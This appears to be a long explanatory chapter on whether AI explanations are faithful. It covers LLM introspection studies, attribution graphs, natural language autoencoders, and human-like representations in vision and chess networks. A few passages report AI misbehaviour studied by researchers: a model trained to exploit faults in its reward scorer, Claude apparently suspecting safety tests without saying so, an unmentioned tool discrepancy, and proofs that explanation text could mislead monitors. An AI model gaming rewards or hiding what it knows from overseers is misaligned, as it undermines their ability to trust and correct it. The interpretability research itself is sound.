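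Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour barely improved its predictions. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, it predicted its new behaviour (35.4 per cent) better than its old behaviour (21.7 per cent), although they had never trained it on questions about the new behaviour.

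Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour disappeared on tasks closer to what users want to know. Models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write. Llama correctly predicted 74.5 per cent of the time whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, at 76.5 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by partly working out its answer and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would explain the failures with long texts, which a model can't work out all at once. It would also mean that a model can predict its answer without being able to give the real reasons for it, much as a loan officer can be sure that she would refuse an applicant but be wrong about her reasons.

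Other comparisons with outside models have given evidence against self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes experiments by Song and others in which language models reported their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and a different model could guess the temperature just as accurately from the same text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. That survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

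### Models with known preferences

Researchers can check a model's stated reason more easily if they have trained the real reason into it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had randomly generated preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. The model was shown examples of choices but not the preferences behind them. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked it how much weight it gave to each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model could not work out the answer from common sense.

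Partway through training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights its choices revealed. More training on choices alone raised these figures to 0.92 and 0.83, so the model's reports of its criteria became accurate without any training in reporting them. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well but did not learn to describe their choices, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth.

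A model can thus do a task well but describe wrongly how it does it, and the same model can later describe it correctly. Someone who read only its reports could not tell whether they were accurate yet. Atkinson and colleagues also found that choosing and reporting relied on more similar parts of the network in models with accurate reports. This suggests that the reports were accurate because they drew on the same stored preferences as the choices.

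### Planting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report on their own activations. For a word such as "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern of numbers that stands for bread. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations as it replied, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before using the word and then identify the concept.

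At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions. In one obvious failure, a model with "ocean" injected replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and warns that other details in the replies, such as how the thought felt, may be invented.

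In another experiment, similar to the one with the swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually answered that it had not. If he had also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as its own. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activity as well as the text, and by altering that activity he could make it claim a choice it had not made.

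Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layers, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections and Llama detected 31.7 per cent, counting only coherent replies. Neither model raised a false alarm in a few dozen control trials, but they correctly named at most about 14 per cent of the concepts. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 per cent were "apple", whatever concept was injected.

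Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Even whether a model reports something odd depends on the question, since at one of the better settings, in 29 per cent of trials, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands.

The rate at which models detect injections varies so much with training and wording that a single figure means little. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), suppressing the part of Gemma 3 27B's activity that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The training that teaches chatbots to refuse may also teach them to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3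 to 39.9 per cent by first having it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Critics doubt that detecting an injection shows a model observing its own state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an injection makes the situation unusual, so a model could pass the test by noticing anything abnormal. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the test doesn't establish introspection, though they don't claim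 that models lack it.

Some apparent successes have simpler causes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting concepts into small models makes them more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. This tendency doesn't explain every case. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, reported 61 per cent of injected concepts without becoming more likely to agree with false statements, but it named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials.

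In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked it which one, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Under the best conditions, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 chose correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. But a simple classifier trained on the model's activations scored 99.1 per cent. When the model itself was untrained, such a classifier still found the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time. A disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can report it without being able to inspect the rest of its computation. The weights a model gave to an applicant's debts and neighbourhood may not leave such an obvious trace.

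## Can reasoning be read from a network's internal activity?

If researchers can find a model's decision in its activations, they don't have to rely on the model's own account of it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that cause it. OpenAI's sparse models have few connections, which makes those computations easier to trace. But most of this research is on ordinary models, which developers trained to perform well without trying to keep their internal computations readable.

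### Why a single unit seldom has a single meaning

Many units in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, so people can't read the network by assigning each unit a single meaning, such as debts or neighbourhoods. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

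Even two units can represent three concepts. Suppose a network represents "debt" by the activations (1, 0), "neighbourhood" by (−0.5, 0.87) and "job tenure" by (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can check for a concept by multiplying each current activation by the matching number for that concept and adding the products. If only debt is present, the sum is 1 for debt and −0.5 for each of the others. If the later units replace negative sums with zero, only the one checking for debt has a non-zero output.

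If debt and neighbourhood are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The checks then give about 0.5 for each of them and −1 for job tenure, which is still clear enough to tell which concepts are present. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost, so the arrangement works only when few concepts occur together. It also makes a single unit uninformative, since an activation of −0.5 in the first unit could mean either neighbourhood or job tenure.

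The sparse autoencoder, which De Santis and colleagues used to pick out visual patterns, tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activations, h, as a longer list of amounts, f₁ to fₙ, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those amounts:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a pattern of activations that the autoencoder has learned, held to a fixed overall size, and fᵢ is how much of that pattern is present. In a common version, training minimises

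|h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where no fᵢ can be negative. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the balance. Given the activations (0.5, 0.87), an ideal autoencoder would report one part debt, one part neighbourhood and no job tenure. Researchers call these patterns *features*, although they are internal to the network, unlike the features in a loan file.

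A person or a language model labels each of the autoencoder's features by looking at the passages in which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training rewards accurate rebuilding from few features, whether or not people can understand those features. They add that a label can predict when a feature is active and still describe only something correlated with what the feature responds to. For example, the label "heavy debts" might fit a feature that really responds to neighbourhoods where heavy debts are common.

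### From features to a chain of causes

A list of features shows what a network represents at some point, but not how one representation leads to another. To trace these links, Ameisen and colleagues trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It learns to imitate the output of a model's ordinary units, using features that are mostly inactive. Replacing those units with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* that is easier to examine. For an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.

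Half is not good enough for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference exactly. Like the remainder in Steerling's concept layer, these terms make the sum come out right whether or not the features mean anything. The researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, in which an arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

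Here aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection for that prompt. The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its activation before the cut-off at low values. Shapley values also add up to a total, but they link the inputs directly to the output, whereas an attribution graph includes the steps in between.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Automatic pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features but also loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group features with related meanings by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the groups.

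The diagram describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answers differently from the original. The diagram becomes evidence about the original only when researchers change something inside the original and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

### Finding the capital of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

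The attribution graph contained two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the first, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. Together, these and the "Texas" features promoted "Austin". The second route was more direct. After labelling the groups of features, Lindsey and colleagues tested them by changing activations in Claude itself.

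| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a word that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

In the last test, researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is hard to explain unless the model was using something that works like "the state is Texas" to find the capital, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would have no separate step where California could be substituted. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required a stronger change to the features.

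The model did all of this before writing any of its answer, so it did not need a chain of thought, and a chain of thought might not have mentioned Texas. The explanation is also easy to follow because it consists of two familiar facts in a familiar order.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the study's addition example, Claude immediately answers that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph shows one path that uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits. Its features act like an entry in a memorised addition table, giving a last digit of 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Later features combine the two results, and the graph shows no carrying of digits from one column to the next. The rough estimate and last digit are enough because 95 is the only whole number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

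Some of the last-digit features were active both in written sums and in lists of academic references, where the model could calculate a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the computation shown in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that add developed separately, as training corrected its answers. The shoppers who said they chose stockings for their quality likewise gave the reason that people expect.

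"Human-like" can describe the form of an explanation or the process that produced an answer. In this case, the network's self-explanation resembles human reasoning in form, but its process does so only in part. People also estimate and remember that 6 and 9 make 15, but few would combine a rough total with a last digit. The graph explains more accurately how the network reached this answer, though a maths teacher would find the false self-explanation more natural.

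### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

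The method's largest known gap is that it doesn't explain *attention*, the part of a language model that moves information between words. The method copies the attention pattern from the original run and treats it as fixed, so it can show what information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found this gap in a prompt that asked for the initials of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, probably because its main effect was on attention. If a bank's language model combined an applicant's address with her missed payments, the graph could show what followed but not why the model combined them.

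The interventions also have limits. The researchers hold activations at altered values up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects on earlier features are bound to appear. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Šekrst and Geld note that the altered features still belong to the transcoder, a stand-in for the original model, but they accept that the check is still partly independent because the original model gives the answer "Sacramento".

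### Turning activations into sentences

Attribution graphs take trained researchers a great deal of work for each prompt. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate code is a piece of English text. The procedure is as follows:

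1. A language model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations for one token, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives these activations in place of a word and writes a few short passages about them.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and produces a new list of activations.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the new activations come closer to the original ones.

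In symbols, if h is the original list of activations, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

|h − R(z)|²

The score that the researchers report is

1 − (average of |h − R(z)|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always guessed m would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

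This score does not require the text to make sense to a person. With untrained copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text deteriorated while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which they had asked what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and later training penalised the verbaliser for straying far from the style of the summaries. The explanations are readable partly because the verbaliser first learned from another model's guesses about what such activations contain.

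The explanations can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

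Researchers can also use the text to steer the model. For a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation and made related edits, such as carrots to cheese. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

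### How often the sentences are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured whether the explanations carry information using five tests in which they knew what the activations should contain. In one, a small square marked either all the correct options in a quiz or only wrong ones, and the explanation had to reveal which. Performance improved with training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6's explanations rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests compare one NLA with another and don't show that an NLA reveals anything that the text doesn't.

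A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The model exploited known faults in the program that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An automated investigator had to find the aim behind this behaviour without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 per cent without one.

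Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations make false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", and that the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. The false claims tend to be close to the truth. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The explanations were more reliable about broad themes than about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

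These findings all concern claims that readers can check against the text. The researchers say their analysis of false claims doesn't cover statements that readers can't check this way, such as that the model is planning a rhyme or hiding something. They also acknowledge that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words.

### Does the text describe the activations or only the prompt?

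A verbaliser might recover the words of the prompt from the activations and paraphrase them. The explanation would then sound like an account of the model's thinking but contain only what people could have read in the prompt. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call this *text inversion*. They studied a related tool, the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Text inversion is a particular risk for these oracles because, as Anthropic describes, part of their training is predicting the text just before or after the recorded token.

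Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle on three tasks where paraphrasing nearby text could not help: predicting the answer to a sum before the model wrote it, detecting that a user's preference had changed an answer when the chain of thought never mentioned the user, and identifying what was missing from an incomplete puzzle. It performed at or near chance on all three, and for the sums it produced the same few numbers whatever the problem. It did better on tasks closer to its training, such as detecting that researchers had slightly altered the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training designed to discourage text inversion brought "modest but significant improvements".

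NLAs have a different training goal, so they may not share these failures, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations that quoted the prompt word for word. The clearest evidence that NLAs can do more than paraphrase comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned copies of four openly available models to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) but never say it. They then gave each copy the same prompts, none of which contained the secret words.

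At positions where the text was identical, the explanations named the copy's own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Explanations that only paraphrased the text could not have produced this difference. But training had made one word unusually important to each copy, and most of what people want to know about a decision won't stand out as strongly.

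Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked the model to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read the NLA's explanations than when it read the text itself. Its activations evidently contained knowledge that it did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much more accurate from the text alone, so an NLA adds less when a strong model can read the text.

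### Can a text identify activations without explaining them?

Šekrst and Geld raise a different objection, that a description can give the reconstructor enough information to identify which activations to rebuild without explaining what those activations do. They compare two ways of referring to Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". If both led the reconstructor to the same activations, both would get the same score, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

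A false explanation could score as well as a true one. In one example, a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only those words, someone could delete the claim about the model's decision, or replace it with an invented purpose, without lowering the score.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out text that misleads its readers. For example, a verbaliser could write "approve" wherever it would now write "refuse", and the reverse, while the reconstructor swaps the words back before doing anything else. The reconstruction score would not change, but a person reading the text would learn the opposite of the truth.

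Denamganaï also tested how well explanations from released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B distinguish true accounts from false ones. A language model acting as judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from close rivals with one or two details changed. Its score was the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that used explanations from the wrong conversations. With the NLA's explanations, the judge scored 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 per cent when it was given the conversation itself. The explanations were much better at revealing which conversation the activations came from, with scores of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen across the methods tested.

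People can usually tell what a conversation was about from its transcript, so an NLA would be more useful if it revealed what caused an answer. Denamganaï tested whether NLAs do this by putting hints in quiz questions, as Chen and colleagues had done for chains of thought. A probe trained on the activations could detect a hint's influence, but the NLAs' explanations never mentioned the hints.

Bazzani and Mossing's results also support this objection. As training continued, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing how Qwen solved maths problems and when a book was written. Detection of a hint's influence did not improve after the first 100 of 500 rounds. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace information that helps an investigator with details that help the reconstructor. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the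 end of training made the explanations substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

Other work on open models has been more encouraging. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations for words in analogies, as in "king − man + woman". When they recorded activations at the words themselves, the explanation of the result named the expected word, here "queen", in 80 to 87 per cent of cases. The subtracted word hardly ever appeared, so the explanations reflected whether a word was added or subtracted. The same NLAs were worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had learned harmful behaviour from narrow training, such as training on bad medical advice, but better than an approach that used no activations.

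The replications agree more than their conclusions suggest. NLAs are fairly good at naming a concept that is strongly present in the activations, even one the model never writes, but poor at showing which of the concepts present affected the output. If a model refused a loan application, an NLA might show that the model had registered the applicant's neighbourhood. The model would do that for any application containing an address, so the NLA's explanation would not show whether the neighbourhood affected the refusal.

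### A post-hoc explanation with a better test?

Attribution graphs and NLA texts are post-hoc explanations, but unlike a heat map or a LIME explanation, they refer to particular states inside the network. Researchers can alter those states and see what the network does next.

In the Dallas case, the explanation implied that replacing Texas with California would produce "Sacramento". If the model had still answered "Austin", that would have been evidence against the explanation. Such a test bears directly on faithfulness, regardless of how convincing the explanation sounds. But it tests only one link at a time, and three-quarters of the prompts never yielded an explanation good enough to test.

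The test built into an NLA is weaker. Its reconstruction score, like the measure of how well LIME's linear model fits the network, shows how closely a substitute matches the original. Neither measures whether people will draw true conclusions from the substitute. The stronger evidence for NLAs comes from steps researchers added afterwards, such as editing the rabbit into a mouse or searching the training data for the source of the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the method as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

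Some hypotheses suggested by NLA explanations are much easier to check than others. In safety tests where Claude could have taken destructive actions while writing code, the explanations suggested in 16 per cent of cases that it suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1 per cent. In other tests, the figure fell or stayed the same when researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected if Claude did suspect a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would behave in the same way. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has an independent record of what the model believed. It would be easier to check a suggestion that a bank's model treats an address as a sign of risk, because the bank could change the address in a few thousand files and count how many decisions changed.

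## What if a network's reasoning is unlike ours?

By changing the address in a few thousand loan files, a bank could learn whether its model uses addresses, but not how the model reasons from them. Suppose researchers worked that out completely and found nothing like the way a loan officer thinks. They would face a dilemma:

1. A faithful account of a network's reasoning describes the steps that produced the output.
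2. Some networks reach their outputs by steps that no person would take.
3. A faithful account of such a network describes those steps, so it doesn't read like human reasoning.
4. An account that does read like human reasoning describes other steps, so it isn't faithful.
5. For such a network, no account of the steps is both faithful and human-like.

Claude's addition fits this pattern, since the model combined a rough total with a memorised last digit but described the method taught in schools.

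The argument is about the steps in a network's reasoning, so it doesn't rule out every faithful explanation in ordinary terms. "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" can be true of a network regardless of the arithmetic that connects the payment to the refusal. An unfamiliar method can also be easy to follow. Most people can understand Claude's way of adding, for example, once someone describes it. The dilemma is most serious when the steps are unlike ours and too numerous or strange for anyone to follow.

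A network's reasoning could be unlike ours. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, warns that preferring intelligible theories may lead scientists away from the truth, because the true explanation may be complex. She quotes a comparison in which a fixed preference for simplicity is no better a guide to a complex truth than a thermometer stuck at zero is to the temperature. But she also argues that intelligibility changes, so a theory nobody can use today may become usable as people develop new concepts and tools.

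Developers can try to make networks reason more like people. People can also try to learn how a network reasons, or they can check its results without following its reasoning.

### Making networks more human-like

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested researchers' common assumption that image classifiers recognise objects by shape, as people do. They used images whose shape and texture conflicted. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent for an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. If the same network correctly labelled an ordinary photograph of an elephant, a zoologist might explain the answer by the trunk and ears, but the network may have relied mainly on the skin.

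The bias toward texture came from the training images rather than the network's design. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on photographs redrawn in other artistic styles, so that texture no longer identified the object, it learned to use shape. Some much larger models came closer to people without training on such images. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that when shape and texture conflict, people go by shape in 96 per cent of cases, most networks in 20 to 30 per cent, and their own model in 87 per cent.

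*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's size and design had essentially no effect on another measure, how well the model matches people's judgements of which objects are alike. Its training data and training goal mattered much more.

In the usual test of such judgements, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. For a network, researchers score each pair of pictures by multiplying their matching activations and adding up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar, and the third picture is the odd one out. The following invented example describes each object by two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "green".

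| Object | Person: animal, green | Network: animal, green |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Grass snake | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Fire engine | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dog | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Lime | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

The person and the network both pick the fire engine as the odd one out when shown the frog, the snake and the fire engine. The frog and the snake have a similarity of 5 for both, but this comes mostly from "animal" for the person and mostly from "green" for the network. The difference shows in their choices only with other pictures, such as the frog, the dog and the lime. For the person, the frog has a similarity of 4 to the dog and only 1 to the lime, so the person picks the lime as the odd one out. The network pairs the frog with the lime and picks the dog.

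Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found this kind of difference. They used 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects and 20 million simulated judgements by VGG-16, an older image classifier. From each set they identified a short list of properties that predicted the judgements, 68 for people and 70 for the network. Most of the properties that mattered to people concerned what things are, such as food or animals. The network relied more on how things look, or on a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in one trained on images with captions.

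Mahner and colleagues found that the overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.55 between people and VGG-16, and that the best-matched individual properties correlated at up to 0.80. But even closely matched properties differed. For example, the network's "animal" property was strong for some cages and mesh and very weak for some animals. Heat maps, artificially generated images and changes to real photographs had all seemed to support the names people gave the network's properties. The mismatch became clear only when the researchers compared the network directly with people. They also found that people and the network often made the same choice based on very different properties.

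Developers can train networks to make more human-like judgements. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues first adjusted one model to imitate human choices and uncertainty. They then had it judge many new sets of three images and trained other networks to reproduce its judgements. In one test, people picked the odd one out of three images showing broadly different kinds of thing. Before this training, the networks matched the majority's choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Afterwards they matched it 66 to 69 per cent of the time, which was higher than the 62 per cent agreement among the participants themselves.

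The training also reorganised the networks' representations. Before it, one network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that they resembled in texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. When the networks were tested on learning new categories from one example each, 32 of 40 results improved. Image networks, at least, can become both more human-like and more accurate.

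### Why the same judgements need not mean the same process

This training rewards a network for matching human judgements, whether or not it reaches them as people do. The similarity did go slightly beyond the judgements themselves, as the trained networks tended to be uncertain about the triplets that took people longest. For broad comparisons, the correlation between network uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. But the training had included human uncertainty, so the networks had partly learned to reproduce this pattern too.

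Similar results can also arise at different stages of processing. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks of several designs matched people's judgements of shapes well. The best match was always in the final layer of the older convolutional networks, but in the middle layers of a newer design trained on images with captions. *MAME*, a study of images that look alike to people or networks, reports that people and networks agree on high-level features but not on early visual processing.

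In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) caution that if a network solves a visual puzzle with a certain mechanism, that mechanism is sufficient for the puzzle, but people may use another. It is just as easy to assume wrongly that a task requires a particular mechanism. Some researchers had thought that one task required feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, but Funke and colleagues argue that it might not.

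Some evidence suggests that networks are less alien than these differences imply. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data learn a shared set of properties, and that these shared properties most resemble activity in the human brain. Images themselves may favour certain ways of representing them. But Chen and Bonner could also reduce each network to fewer than ten of these properties with little effect on its measured resemblance to the brain. The measure therefore depends on a small part of the network, and the rest could work very differently from the brain without lowering the score.

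To escape the dilemma this way, developers would need to make the network's reasoning process human-like, but current tests mostly measure its judgements. A loan model trained to agree with experienced officers would reach the same verdicts more often, but it might do so by using the neighbourhood code. Where a network does better than any person, making it more human-like could also lose that advantage.

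### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from its activations. AlphaZero may also use concepts that humans don't. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

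Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract concepts that people don't have and teach them to people. They looked for positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, AlphaZero searches ahead through many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play that it chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a pattern of numbers, v, that satisfies

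v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after move t of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the list for a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. So v measures something that is more present throughout the chosen line than in the rejected ones. For lines chosen because they avoid something, the method reverses the inequality. Among the patterns that fit, it favours those with few non-zero numbers, so that each represents as little as possible besides the concept.

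Many such patterns could be familiar ideas or accidents of one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this taught the student more than training on random positions did. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
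- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each pattern from the activations produced by AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those produced by grandmasters' games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

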